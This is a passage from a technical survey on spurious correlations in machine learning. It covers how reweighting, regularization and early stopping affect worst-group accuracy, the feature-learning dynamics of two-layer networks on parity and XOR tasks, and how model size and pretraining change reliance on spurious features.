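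The next table applies this to the earlier training set of 1,000 examples, with each of the 50 minority examples given a weight of 19. The second column shows the minority weight relative to the majority weight after memorization.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Relative minority weight | Majority shortfall left after memorization | Minority test error, reweighted | Minority test error, ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
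| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 50% | 93% | 100% |
| 10 | 7.2 | 91% | 33% | 100% |
| 100 | 16.1 | 99% | 18% | 99% |

The reweighted model gets close to the core-only error of 16% only when the penalty prevents nearly all memorization of the majority. ERM stays near 100% because it has no group weights to restore. (These errors are higher than the 79% for the max-margin classifier because the squared loss also penalizes margins above 1.)

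The experiments show this pattern. The penalty helps because it discourages memorization, and it helps only a model whose loss would favour the core feature if the model could not memorize.

### Why reweighting works if training stops early

Early stopping limits memorization by shortening training. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis analyze how class weights change the order in which a model learns. Their simplified network replaces the internal features of each training example with a vector that training can set freely. The outputs are $WH$, where $H$ contains these vectors and $W$ is the final layer. Training fits the outputs to the labels with the squared loss.

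Suppose the data have four classes, two of them with $R$ times as many examples as the other two. The label matrix then splits into three independent distinctions, each with a strength $\sigma$ (a singular value of the matrix). Starting from very small weights of scale $e^{-\delta}$, the model has learned a fraction

$$\frac{1}{1+(\sigma e^{2\delta}-1)\,e^{-2\sigma t}}$$

of a distinction by time $t$. This is an S-shaped curve that stays near 0, rises quickly at a time proportional to $1/\sigma$, and then levels off at 1. The weights multiply each strength by a further factor.

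The table below gives the learning times for $R=10$, scaled so that the slowest distinction without weights takes 1. The weighted column uses weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size.

| Distinction | Strength $\sigma$ | Time, unweighted | Time, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two large classes | $\sqrt R=3.16$ | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Large classes from small ones | $\sqrt{(R+1)/2}=2.35$ | 0.43 | 0.34 |
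| Between the two small classes | 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Without weights, the gap between the first and last distinctions, relative to the first, is $\sqrt R-1$, which grows without limit as the imbalance increases. With weights, it never exceeds $\sqrt2-1$, or about 41%. Both versions end with the same outputs, so the weights help only during training.

Full inverse-frequency weights would overcorrect in this model. They multiply the strength of the distinction between the small classes by $R$ relative to that between the large ones, so the model would learn to tell the small classes apart sooner than the large ones, by a factor of $\sqrt R$.

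Zhao and Thrampoulidis compared the theory with a small convolutional network trained on four MNIST digits, two with 100 examples and two with 10. Without weights, the network separated the large classes from each other by step 40, the large from the small by step 150, and the small from each other at step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, it learned all the classes at similar rates and did well on them by step 70. Its accuracy on test images of the small classes also improved earlier. When 0 and 1 were the small classes, however, the weighted network classified them correctly from the start. Zhao and Thrampoulidis attribute this to the two digits being easy to tell apart, but the overshoot predicted for full weights could also contribute.

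The analysis concerns class imbalance and has no spurious attribute. Because every example has its own free features, the model can't represent the difference between recognizing a bird and memorizing a photograph. The analysis explains why weights affect training early on, but not why the solution at that point should generalize.

In the two-point example, reweighting delays the classifier's failure, so stopping in time preserves the benefit of reweighting. But stopping early can harm an unweighted classifier. In the four-point dataset, for example, the spurious feature's share of the weights falls only with longer training.

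Choosing when to stop usually requires validation data with group labels. The choice is easier than usual on Waterbirds because its validation set is balanced in the same way as its test set. Sagawa and colleagues warned in 2019 that a validation set as skewed as the training set would make the choice harder and noisier. Zhai and colleagues also point to comparisons on real-world datasets in which these methods did not significantly improve on ERM even with early stopping.

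### When a penalty creates the reliance

The 2025 paper *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, by Bombari and Mondelli, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied ERM without group weights, using *ridge regression*, which minimizes the squared error plus an $L_2$ penalty.

Each input has $d$ core coordinates and $d$ spurious ones. The label is a linear function of the core coordinates plus noise, and the spurious coordinates are only correlated with the core ones. To measure reliance, Bombari and Mondelli replace an input's core coordinates with those of an unrelated example and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label. For example, a model that still tends to predict "boat" after a truck replaces the boat in front of a blue background is relying on the background.

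Without a penalty, and with more examples than input dimensions, the expected reliance is exactly zero. Least squares recovers the true coefficients apart from an error due to label noise, and the true coefficients on the spurious coordinates are zero because the background adds no information once the core coordinates are known.

With a penalty, the reliance in high dimensions is close to

$$\theta^{\top}\Sigma\,(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}P\,\Sigma\,\theta,$$

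where $\theta$ contains the true coefficients, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and $P$ keeps only the spurious coordinates. The effective penalty $\tau$ is somewhat larger than $\lambda$ and solves

$$1-\frac{\lambda}{\tau}=\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\big((\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\Sigma\big).$$

With 2,000 examples and 800 dimensions, for instance, $\tau$ lies between $\lambda$ and $1.67\lambda$.

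### Two correlated features

The formula is easiest to understand with one core feature and one spurious feature, each of variance 1, with correlation $a$ between them. The true coefficients are $(1,0)$. Writing $t$ for the effective penalty, the learned weights are

$$w_{\text{core}}=\frac{1+t-a^2}{(1+t)^2-a^2},\qquad w_{\text{spu}}=\frac{a\,t}{(1+t)^2-a^2}.$$

The spurious feature has covariance $a$ with the label, so the reliance is

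$$a\,w_{\text{spu}}=\frac{a^2t}{(1+t)^2-a^2}.$$

It is largest at $t=\sqrt{1-a^2}$. The table uses $a=0.9$, and its last column gives how often the output would have the wrong sign if the two features were independent normal variables at test time.

| Effective penalty $t$ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Reliance | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 10% |
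| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 23% |

Reliance rises at first because splitting the weight between two correlated features reduces the norm. The weights $(0.5,0.5)$ give nearly the same output as $(1,0)$ with half the squared norm. Reliance falls under a heavy penalty only because the penalty shrinks the whole output toward zero. The spurious weight keeps growing relative to the core weight, from 63% of the core weight at $t=0.44$ to 88% at $t=10$. A classifier uses only the sign of the output, so the later fall in reliance would not help it.

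Bombari and Mondelli also proved that, with enough examples per dimension and uncorrelated core coordinates of equal variance, the penalty with the lowest average test loss lies in the range where reliance still rises as the penalty grows. Tuning a penalty on ordinary validation data can therefore make a model depend more on the background. The 2019 results for ERM on CelebA are consistent with this, since the strong penalty raised average accuracy by 1.0 point and lowered worst-group accuracy by 3.3 points. However, the drop in worst-group accuracy amounts to about six test images, so it is weak support.

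### The penalty built into a wide model

A model trained with no penalty can still behave as if it had one. Bombari and Mondelli considered random-features regression,

$$f(z)=\phi(Vz)\cdot\theta,$$

where $V$ is a fixed random matrix, $\phi$ is a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate, and training adjusts only the $p$ weights in $\theta$. When $p$ is much larger than the number of examples $n$, and $n$ is proportional to the input dimension, its predictions approach those of linear ridge regression with penalty

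$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{2d}{n}\,\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2}+\frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda.$$

Here $\mu_1$ measures the linear part of $\phi$, and $\tilde\mu^2$ measures the size of its nonlinear remainder. Both come from the Hermite coefficients of $\phi$. The theorem assumes $\phi$ is an odd function, such as tanh.

The first term remains when $\lambda=0$. In high dimensions, the nonlinear part of $\phi$ acts like the noise features in the earlier linear model, so the model can use it to memorize individual examples. If each correction adds $s^2/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ to the squared norm, the smallest-norm interpolator minimizes

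$$\|w\|^2+\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}\sum_i r_i^2,$$

where $w$ now contains only the weights on the real features. This is ridge regression with a total penalty of $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. The easier it is to memorize, the larger the built-in penalty.

In the simulations, $d$ was 400 and $n$ was 2,000. For tanh, the ratio $\tilde\mu^2/\mu_1^2$ is roughly 0.1, so the built-in penalty is about 0.04, and the model relied on the spurious feature even at $\lambda=0$. With a nearly linear activation, whose ratio was 0.01, the model hardly relied on it. A two-layer network trained on colored MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 boats and trucks also relied substantially on the spurious feature with little or no penalty.

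The width $p$ appears only in the second term, so once a model is wide enough for the theorem to apply, widening it further weakens the explicit penalty but leaves the built-in one unchanged. More training examples reduce the built-in penalty.

### Why the two sets of results do not conflict

A penalty has opposite effects in the ridge regression theory and the group DRO experiments because the unpenalized solutions differ. In the regression problem, the unpenalized linear model is already right because the label depends only on the core coordinates, the model receives them without noise, and it has too few dimensions to memorize. A penalty can only move it away from that solution. Without a penalty, a large reweighted classifier fits the training data exactly, and this memorization cancels the effect of the group weights. A penalty moves the classifier back toward the solution those weights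 were meant to produce.

The effect of regularization also depends on the loss. Least squares with more examples than dimensions has a single finite solution without a penalty. The logistic loss has no finite solution on separable data, and training without a penalty leads to the same max-margin classifier as shrinking the penalty to zero, so unpenalized training already favours small norms.

In practice, whether regularization helps depends mostly on group weights. In both of Sagawa and colleagues' papers, ERM had poor worst-group accuracy under strong penalties, and regression theory gives one reason why a penalty might even increase ERM's reliance on spurious attributes. Their small ERM models also did badly without a penalty, probably because the core features were noisy. The regression theorem would not predict this result.

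### One route among several

Zhai and colleagues' theorems and the penalty sweep both suggest that substantial regularization is nearly necessary for reweighting and group DRO to work with the usual losses and long training. But subsampling worked in the same sweep with almost no penalty, and losses that multiply margins or have longer tails keep group weights effective after interpolation. Zhai and colleagues suggest changing the loss, using more data, and pretraining, which changes the starting point.

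Once a method has changed the solution in one of these ways, adding a penalty may help less. When Lai and Muthukumar adjusted margins by group size in a simulation with a 4% minority, a larger ridge penalty still lowered worst-group error, but only within the constant factor their theory allows.

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) reports a similar division among methods that use masks to show a network which parts of an image to ignore. For four of the methods, accuracy on one complex dataset depended on weight decay, a form of $L_2$ penalty, and not on the share of images with masks. Another setup failed only when it had no masks, and weight decay did not affect it.

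There is still little evidence from large language models. *STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to label patient–clinician messages. Standard group DRO lowered the three smaller models' F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for the main labels by 1.9 points on average. The paper's own version smooths the group losses over time and never reduces the weight of an easy group. Adding stronger regularization to this version improved the validation losses of all nine groups and narrowed their range from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29. The groups are types of message content, some rare and some hard, so the gain may not come from less reliance on a spurious attribute.

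## How core and spurious features grow during training in two-layer networks

Most of the theory so far treats the features as fixed. A linear classifier receives them as coordinates, and training only sets their weights. A neural network must also learn to detect the features, and it may learn to detect water long before a duck's bill. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a strong and frequent spurious feature can have an early lead over the core feature even in the neural tangent kernel regime, where a network is so wide that its features barely change. When the features do change, the lead can grow much faster.

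Three analyses describe how these features grow in two-layer networks, and they differ on whether the core feature is learned late or not at all. Below, $p$ is the share of training examples in the majority groups.

### Growth in proportion to the square

*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) modelled an image as three patches in random order. One patch is the core feature, $\beta_c\,y\,v_c$, another is the spurious feature, $\beta_s\,a\,v_s$, and the third is noise. The vectors $v_c$ and $v_s$ are perpendicular and have length 1, so $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ are the strengths of the two features.

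The network is a small convolutional one. It applies each of its $J$ filters to every patch and adds up the cubes of the responses:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\big(w_j\cdot x^{(k)}\big)^3.$$

The cube is a simple nonlinear activation function that keeps the sign of the response. The network applies every filter to every patch, so the order of the patches doesn't matter.

Let $c_j=w_j\cdot v_c$ and $s_j=w_j\cdot v_s$ measure how strongly filter $j$ responds to each feature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes them by

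$$\Delta c_j=3\eta\,\beta_c^3\,(L_{\text{maj}}+L_{\text{min}})\,c_j^2,\qquad \Delta s_j=3\eta\,\beta_s^3\,(L_{\text{maj}}-L_{\text{min}})\,s_j^2.$$

The gradient of the logistic loss weights each example by $1/(1+e^{\text{margin}})$. $L_{\text{maj}}$ and $L_{\text{min}}$ are the sums of these values over the majority and minority examples, each divided by the size of the training set. Both groups strengthen the core feature, but the minority weakens the spurious one.

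The squares come from differentiating the cube. A filter that barely responds to a feature gets almost no gradient toward it, and the gradient grows with the response. In a linear model, by contrast, the first gradient step doesn't depend on the current weights.

At the start of training all margins are near zero, so every example contributes about $1/2$. The spurious feature then has the larger coefficient if

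$$\beta_s^3\,(2p-1)>\beta_c^3.$$

With a 95% majority, the spurious feature has to be only about 4% stronger than the core feature to meet this condition. With balanced groups, its coefficient is zero.

The theorem assumes small initial weights, of scale $\sigma_0$, and a spurious feature that is much stronger than the core one. Up to logarithmic factors, it covers only the first $1/(\eta\beta_s^3\sigma_0)$ steps. By the end of those steps, at least one filter responds strongly to the spurious feature, while every filter's response to the core feature is still about as small as at initialization. The network classifies by the spurious attribute alone, so its average accuracy is $p$ and its worst-group accuracy is 0.

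### Why a small advantage grows

The equation $x'=cx^2$ describes this kind of growth in continuous time. Starting from $x_0$, its solution is

$$x(t)=\frac{x_0}{1-c\,x_0\,t},$$

which changes slowly for a long time and then shoots up as $t$ approaches $1/(c\,x_0)$. Suppose both features start at $x_0$, and the spurious coefficient is $3c$ while the core coefficient is $c$. The spurious feature takes off at $t=1/(3c\,x_0)$. At that moment the core feature has reached $x_0/(1-\tfrac13)$, so it has grown only 1.5-fold. If growth were exponential instead, the core feature would have grown tenfold by the time the spurious one had grown a thousandfold.

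In a network, the spurious feature can't grow forever, because $L_{\text{maj}}$ shrinks as the majority margins rise. Training therefore goes through a plateau, a sudden change and another plateau. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes this pattern more generally in two-layer networks that start from small weights and learn one feature after another.

The starting values matter as much as the coefficients. In the example above, the core feature would start growing rapidly first if one filter's initial core response were more than three times as large as any filter's initial spurious response. This is less likely in a network with many filters, because its largest initial responses to the two features are usually similar.

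Deng and colleagues tested the theory by training a network with 40 filters on 10,000 synthetic examples, 98% of them in the majority group. The spurious feature had strength 1 and the core feature 0.2, which made the spurious coefficient 120 times as large as the core one. Under the simple equation, the core feature would grow by less than 1% before the spurious one began to grow rapidly. After training to convergence, the network had 97.7% average accuracy and 0% worst-group accuracy. When they swapped the two strengths and kept the 98% majority, the network learned the core feature.

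The 0% result looks permanent, but the update equations suggest otherwise. The core feature's update is never negative, so a filter that starts with a positive core response keeps improving. It just does so very slowly. The spurious feature stops growing when $L_{\text{maj}}=L_{\text{min}}$. If we ignore the noise patches, the sum of the two is then $2p(1-p)$, or about 0.04 for a 98% majority, compared with 0.5 at the start. Together with the 120-fold difference in coefficients, this means the core feature would need roughly 1,500 times as long as the spurious one to take off. A training run could easily appear to have converged on such a plateau. (Deng and colleagues' remedy is to train first on a small balanced subset and then add the other data gradually.)

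### How complexity and correlation set the delay

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied the later part of training on tasks where they could set each feature's difficulty. Each input is a list of $+1$s and $-1$s. The core feature is a function of some coordinates and always equals the label. The spurious feature is a function of other coordinates and equals the label on a fraction $p$ of examples. The remaining coordinates are irrelevant.

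They used two kinds of function:

- A *parity* function of degree $d$ is the product of $d$ coordinates. Knowing all but one of them gives no information about the product, so a network gets very little guidance until it has found the whole set. Learning time grows exponentially with $d$.
- A *staircase* function takes the sign of $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\dots$, ending with the product of $d$ coordinates. A network can learn it one term at a time, and learning time grows only polynomially.

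In the main experiments, Qiu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 neurons on new random examples at every step, so it had no fixed training set to memorize. They measured how long the network took to almost match the core feature on balanced data.

Simpler spurious features generally caused longer delays in learning the core feature. A spurious feature nearly as complex as the core one still slowed learning noticeably. The delay changed little as the share $p$ rose to about 80%, then increased sharply. Even at 99%, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

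The gradients at initialization determine the order of learning. For parities, the gradient toward a feature's coordinates shrinks quickly as the degree rises, and the spurious feature's gradient is also multiplied by $2p-1$. For a spurious parity of degree 4 and a core parity of degree 10, in 21 dimensions with a 90% majority, Qiu and colleagues' formula gives a spurious gradient about 16 times as large as the core one.

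The delay itself comes from what the spurious feature does to the loss once the network has learned it. The best output based on the spurious feature alone is

$$\ln\!\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)$$

times that feature. At this output, each majority example has a weight of $1-p$ in the gradient and each minority example has a weight of $p$. Multiplying by the groups' shares gives a total of $p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p)$. Without a spurious correlation, every example would have a weight of $1/2$ at this stage. The gradient toward the core feature is therefore $4p(1-p)$ times what it would otherwise be. This is the same reduction that slows the core feature in Deng and colleagues' equations.

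| Majority share $p$ | Core gradient, relative to no correlation | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.96 | 1.04 times |
| 80% | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 0.36 | 2.8 times |
| 95% | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 0.04 | 25 times |

A simpler spurious feature causes a longer delay because the network learns it sooner, so the reduction applies for more of the training run.

In the table, the slowdown is mild up to about 80% and steep afterwards, which may also explain the apparent threshold there. Qiu and colleagues suggest two other causes. One is that the spurious gradient exceeds the core gradient only above a certain correlation, but for the two parities above, their formula gives about 52%, too low to explain the threshold. The other is that gradient descent has more trouble undoing the spurious feature when the correlation is strong.

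The delay in learning the core feature is only sometimes a separate phase. With parities of degree 4 and 10, the network relied entirely on the spurious feature before it began to learn the core one, but it learned parts of both at the same time with staircases of degree 7 and 14.

### Separate neurons for each feature

In these Boolean tasks, the neurons split into two groups according to their first-layer weights. *Spurious neurons* put most of their weight on the spurious coordinates early in training and almost always kept it there. The remaining neurons, called *core neurons*, gradually shifted their weight to the core coordinates. The same split appeared in a four-layer network.

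Because its activation is a ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, a spurious neuron rarely changes groups. If its weights on the spurious coordinates are large enough, those coordinates alone determine whether the neuron is on, and it can't detect a product of core coordinates. Qiu and colleagues proved that its gradient on the core coordinates is then exactly zero, assuming the rest of the network already responds equally strongly to every value of the core feature.

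Their evidence for a similar division in image models is weaker. They retrained the final layer of a ResNet-50 on balanced Waterbirds data, once to predict the bird type and once to predict the background, and counted the neurons with large weights each time. They found 135 neurons for the bird, 72 for the background, and only 6 in both sets. But random sets of 135 and 72 from the 1,622 neurons active before retraining would also overlap by about 6 on average. On CelebA the overlap was 12, compared with about 14 expected by chance. The two features mostly use different neurons, but no more so than if each feature's neurons were chosen independently.

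The spurious neurons can persist after the network stops depending on them. Qiu and colleagues checked this by retraining the final layer to predict the spurious feature from the network's internal representation. When $p$ was high, the spurious feature remained easy to recover long after the network had learned the core feature, even with regularization, but it faded when $p$ was about 60%.

One reason for this is that, once the network classifies by the core feature with a margin of $\gamma_c$, the additional output from the spurious feature that minimizes the loss is still positive, because majority examples outnumber minority ones. Qiu and colleagues write that this output would go to zero if $\gamma_c$ grew without limit. Minimizing their loss formula instead gives a limit of $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is half the value before the network learned the core feature and the same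 limit as in the four-point dataset. The limit is 1.10 for a 90% majority and 0.20 for a 60% majority, which fits the fading at low correlations. In both cases, a large enough core margin outweighs the spurious output.

### A linear shortcut in the XOR problem

Deng and colleagues' theorem covers only the early part of training, and Qiu and colleagues make separate assumptions for each stage, so neither analysis follows an ordinary training procedure from start to finish. In June 2026, LaBonte and Muthukumar partly filled this gap in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*.

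Each input has $d$ coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two, $-x_1x_2$, which is $+1$ when they differ. Neither coordinate alone is informative about the label, and no linear classifier on the two can separate the classes. The third coordinate is the spurious feature, which equals the label on a fraction $p$ of the examples, and the other $d-3$ are random. The earlier max-margin results showed that a classifier may use the spurious feature even when a linear rule on the core feature is perfect, but here the core feature requires a nonlinear rule.

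The network averages the outputs of its ReLU neurons, each multiplied by an output weight $a$. SGD trains both layers on the logistic loss, with new examples at every step. All weights start small, at a scale $\theta$.

The theorem assumes that the minority share $1-p$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as the dimension $d$ grows, the learning rate $\eta$ is small, the batches are large, and the network has more than about $\log^5 d$ neurons. After at most about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps, the network classifies nearly all majority examples correctly and nearly all minority examples incorrectly. The fraction of exceptions in each group goes to zero as $d$ grows. Another researcher had earlier proved that this many steps are enough to learn XOR without a spurious feature.

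### How the shortcut gets ahead and suppresses the core feature

Let $w_{\text{spu}}$ be a neuron's weight on the spurious coordinate and $w_{\text{core}}$ the part of its weights that helps to compute XOR. In a very short first phase, each neuron's spurious weight takes the same sign as its output weight. After that, the neuron's output on the spurious feature has the right sign for the majority, and both parts of its weights can grow:

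$$\Delta |w_{\text{spu}}|\approx\eta\,\big(|w_{\text{spu}}|+\theta\big),\qquad \Delta \|w_{\text{core}}\|\lesssim\eta\,\|w_{\text{core}}\|+\frac{\eta\,\theta\,\log^C d}{\sqrt d}.$$

The symbols $\approx$ and $\lesssim$ leave out constant factors, and $C$ is a constant. Growth is exponential here, whereas it is explosive in Deng and colleagues' model. The two features have similar growth rates, but the spurious feature outgrows the core feature because its constant term is about $\sqrt d$ times as large, which gives it a large early lead.

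This difference comes from the nonlinearity of XOR. While a neuron stays on, its output is linear in $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a linear function of those coordinates is uncorrelated with the label. The neuron gets a useful gradient toward XOR only from inputs so close to its switching point that $x_1$ and $x_2$ determine whether it is on. In high dimensions, very few inputs are that close at the start. Learning the spurious coordinate does not require such inputs, and after about $\log\log(d)/\eta$ steps, this coordinate controls the network's predictions on nearly all inputs.

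The rest of the proof shows that the core feature doesn't catch up. Majority examples now have a margin near some positive number $\gamma$, and minority examples have a margin near $-\gamma$. The spurious weight changes by roughly

$$\Delta w_{\text{spu}}\approx\eta\,w_{\text{spu}}\Big(\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma}}-(1-p)\Big).$$

Its growth slows as $\gamma$ rises, but it continues as long as the minority share is below $1/(1+e^{\gamma})$. The proof needs a vanishing minority share to meet this condition.

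The core feature is already behind in this phase, and the growing spurious feature now also shrinks the core feature's gradient in two ways. First, majority examples have large margins and so contribute little to the gradient, and there are too few minority examples to compensate. Second, a neuron with a large spurious weight switches on and off according to the spurious coordinate, so even fewer inputs are close enough to the switching point to provide a gradient toward XOR. In Qiu and colleagues' work, spurious neurons stop learning about the core coordinates for much the same reason.

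### When the minority share stays fixed

With a fixed minority share, the spurious weight's update turns negative once $\gamma$ exceeds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the weight begins to shrink and the suppression can ease. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with 100 dimensions and 10 neurons, networks trained with a large enough minority did learn XOR. Several neurons learned it around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. The neurons again split into core and spurious groups, with more core neurons when the minority was larger. The spurious neurons shrank but did not disappear.

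They also calculated when the core feature would overtake the spurious one in a single idealized neuron. If the spurious weight has settled at its equilibrium and the core weight starts at $w_0$, the time in units of $1/\eta$ steps is about

$$\frac{\ln\!\big(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0\big)}{2p(1-p)\,\gamma^*},\qquad \gamma^*=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The reduced gradient $2p(1-p)$ appears once more. With $w_0=0.001$, the formula gives 18 for a 90% majority, 84 for 99% and 571 for 99.9%.

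This formula is at best a rough guide. It gives a time of 33 for a 60% majority, which is longer than for a 90% majority. This happens because the idealization sets the neuron's output weight equal to its spurious weight, so a weak spurious feature also slows the growth of the core one. The idealized neuron also learns both features, whereas the neurons in the simulations specialized in one or the other. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave open a full proof for the fixed-share case.

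### Delayed or blocked

With unlimited new examples and a minority that doesn't vanish, the evidence suggests that spurious features delay the learning of core features rather than prevent it. Qiu and colleagues' networks learned the core feature even with a 99% majority, and so did the networks in the XOR simulations when the minority was large enough. The XOR theorem proves failure only within a certain number of steps. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) analyzes another two-layer convolutional network and also finds that ERM learns both features. How well it learns each depends mostly on how strongly that feature correlates with the label. Longer ERM training improved the core features in that work.

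A long enough delay is still a failure in practice. At a 99.9% majority, $4p(1-p)$ is 0.004, which gives a 250-fold slowdown during which the network depends on the spurious feature.

None of the three analyses shows that a wider network does worse. Deng and colleagues' theorem and the XOR theorem both assume enough neurons for their averages and starting values to be typical, and neither compares networks of different widths. Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that width could help, because if the spurious neurons no longer learn about the core feature, a small network may have too few neurons left to learn it. They infer this from their lemma and don't demonstrate it by varying the width. The XOR simulations also match their theorem only loosely, because the networks had 10 neurons, while $\log^5 d$ is already about 2,000 when $d=100$.

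With limited data, a network may never learn the core feature well, rather than just learning it later. When Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 20,000 parity examples, many runs ended with little correlation with the core feature, and the outcome depended heavily on the random initial weights. On 60,000 staircase examples with a 90% majority, the final correlation with the core feature was 0.56, compared with 0.76 for balanced groups (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Higher majority shares made these results worse.

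A network trained repeatedly on the same examples can memorize the minority examples while the core feature is still developing, which would remove the remaining training signal for that feature. Slow core learning and memorization may therefore reinforce each other in large networks trained on fixed datasets, but the theorems don't establish this. In the XOR problem, SGD uses new examples at every step, and Deng and colleagues' proof covers only a period in which the filters' responses to noise stay small.

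## How worst-group accuracy changes with width, depth and pretraining

The theorems on two-layer networks don't compare networks of different widths, so the evidence on size comes from experiments. In the 2020 experiments, larger models had lower worst-group accuracy when training reweighted the groups, while under plain ERM worst-group accuracy was low at every size. Pham and colleagues tested a much wider range of networks in 2021. They used ERM because people who don't know the groups in their data can't reweight them. Larger networks never had clearly lower worst-group accuracy than smaller ones, and some had higher.

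### Larger networks under ordinary training

Pham and colleagues varied depth with ResNets of 18 to 152 layers and with VGG networks, an older convolutional design. They varied width with narrower versions of ResNet18 and of MobileNet, a network designed for phones. For the language task MultiNLI, they used BERT models of different depths and widths. They trained the ResNets and BERT models from random weights and from *pretrained* weights, which had already been learned on a large general dataset. For images, this was ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. On CelebA, they used the usual task of predicting blond hair, with gender as the spurious attribute, and a second task of predicting lipstick, with earrings as the spurious attribute.

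Training continued until accuracy on the training set was close to 100%. The table shows how worst-group accuracy changed as the networks grew.

| Starting weights | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CelebA, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Improved | Improved | No clear change |
| Random | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

On Waterbirds, the pretrained ResNet152 had about 18.39% lower worst-group error than the pretrained ResNet18, though the paper doesn't specify whether the reduction is relative or in percentage points. ERM's worst-group accuracy was low to begin with. The paper lists it as 39.5% on Waterbirds, 58.4% on CelebA and 67.5% on MultiNLI, 10 to 45 points below the published results for group DRO. A larger network is therefore a poor substitute for available group labels, as Pham and colleagues also point out.

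Two features of the design make the trends harder to interpret. All sizes in a series used the same learning rate and weight decay, so some of the differences may reflect how well those settings suited each network. The flat results on Waterbirds for networks trained from random weights may also mean little, because 4,795 photographs are very few for learning to recognize birds from scratch, and if every network does this badly, extra layers are unlikely to make much difference.

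### How these experiments differ from those of 2020

The most important difference between the 2020 experiments and those of Pham and colleagues is the training objective. In the 2020 experiments, only the small models trained with reweighting had fairly good worst-group accuracy, so increasing model size could lower it much only with reweighting, which Pham and colleagues did not use.

The two studies also cover different ranges of model size. The best reweighted models in the 2020 study were too small to fit their training data. Pham and colleagues mostly compared standard architectures that could all fit nearly all of theirs, so most of their comparisons would not show a change that happens when a model first becomes able to interpolate. But they also repeated the two older setups under ERM, varying the width of a ResNet10 and the number of random features. Worst-group error on Waterbirds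 and on the blond hair task fell to around 50% and stayed there.

Finally, the starting points differ, and neither of the 2020 setups involved fine-tuning a whole pretrained network, which is now the usual practice. The next table lists the combinations.

| Training | Model | Worst-group accuracy as size grew |
|---|---|---|
| Groups reweighted | Random features or ResNet10 | Worse once the model fit all its training data |
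| Groups subsampled | Random features or ResNet10 | Better |
| Plain ERM | Random features or ResNet10 | Poor at every size |
| Plain ERM | Standard networks from random weights | No clear change |
| Plain ERM | Pretrained networks, fine-tuned | Better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, no clear change on CelebA |
| Classes balanced | Pretrained networks, fine-tuned | Mostly better |
| Groups reweighted | Pretrained networks, fine-tuned | Not tested in these studies |

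The combination in the last row is untested, and only testing it would show whether the original finding carries over to current practice. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) came close in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They fine-tuned pretrained networks with reweighted groups and found that worst-group accuracy fell during training on several datasets, so reweighting can lose its effect even with pretraining. But they used one architecture per dataset for this test and did not vary its size.

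### Scaling with balanced classes

The second-to-last row of the table comes from LaBonte and colleagues, who studied both class balancing and model size. They fine-tuned six sizes of the convolutional network ConvNeXt-V2 (3.4 to 87.7 million parameters) and five sizes of BERT (4.4 to 109 million), each with and without class balancing.

With a suitable balancing method, scaling up raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12 points among models that interpolated and up to 40 points among models that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger models had similar or lower worst-group accuracy, with the sharpest declines on CivilComments. Average accuracy rose with model size in every case, even when worst-group accuracy fell.

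The 12-point gain among interpolating models is more relevant to the dispute about overparameterization than the 40-point figure. BERT never fit all of MultiNLI at any size, and LaBonte and colleagues single out that dataset for large gains. MultiNLI's classes are already balanced, so class balancing can't explain an improvement there. Very small language models are also bad at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, so much of the gain may come from better language understanding.

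Worst-group accuracy kept rising well past interpolation on Waterbirds and CelebA, but fell slightly after it on CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that the spurious-core information ratio may be more favourable on the two image datasets, but they did not measure it.

They also repeated Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments with balanced classes. On Waterbirds, size now helped much more, whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size but the trend stayed flat, although it had been upward with ConvNeXt-V2. The benefit of scaling therefore depends on the architecture as well as the balance of the data. (LaBonte and colleagues describe the 2020 harm from width as a result of ERM on imbalanced classes, but it appeared when the groups were reweighted.)

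### How pretraining could change the cost of the core feature

According to the memorization argument, a classifier uses the background because relying on the core feature would leave too many exceptions to memorize. A pretrained network may already have features that identify the bird more clearly, which would leave fewer exceptions.

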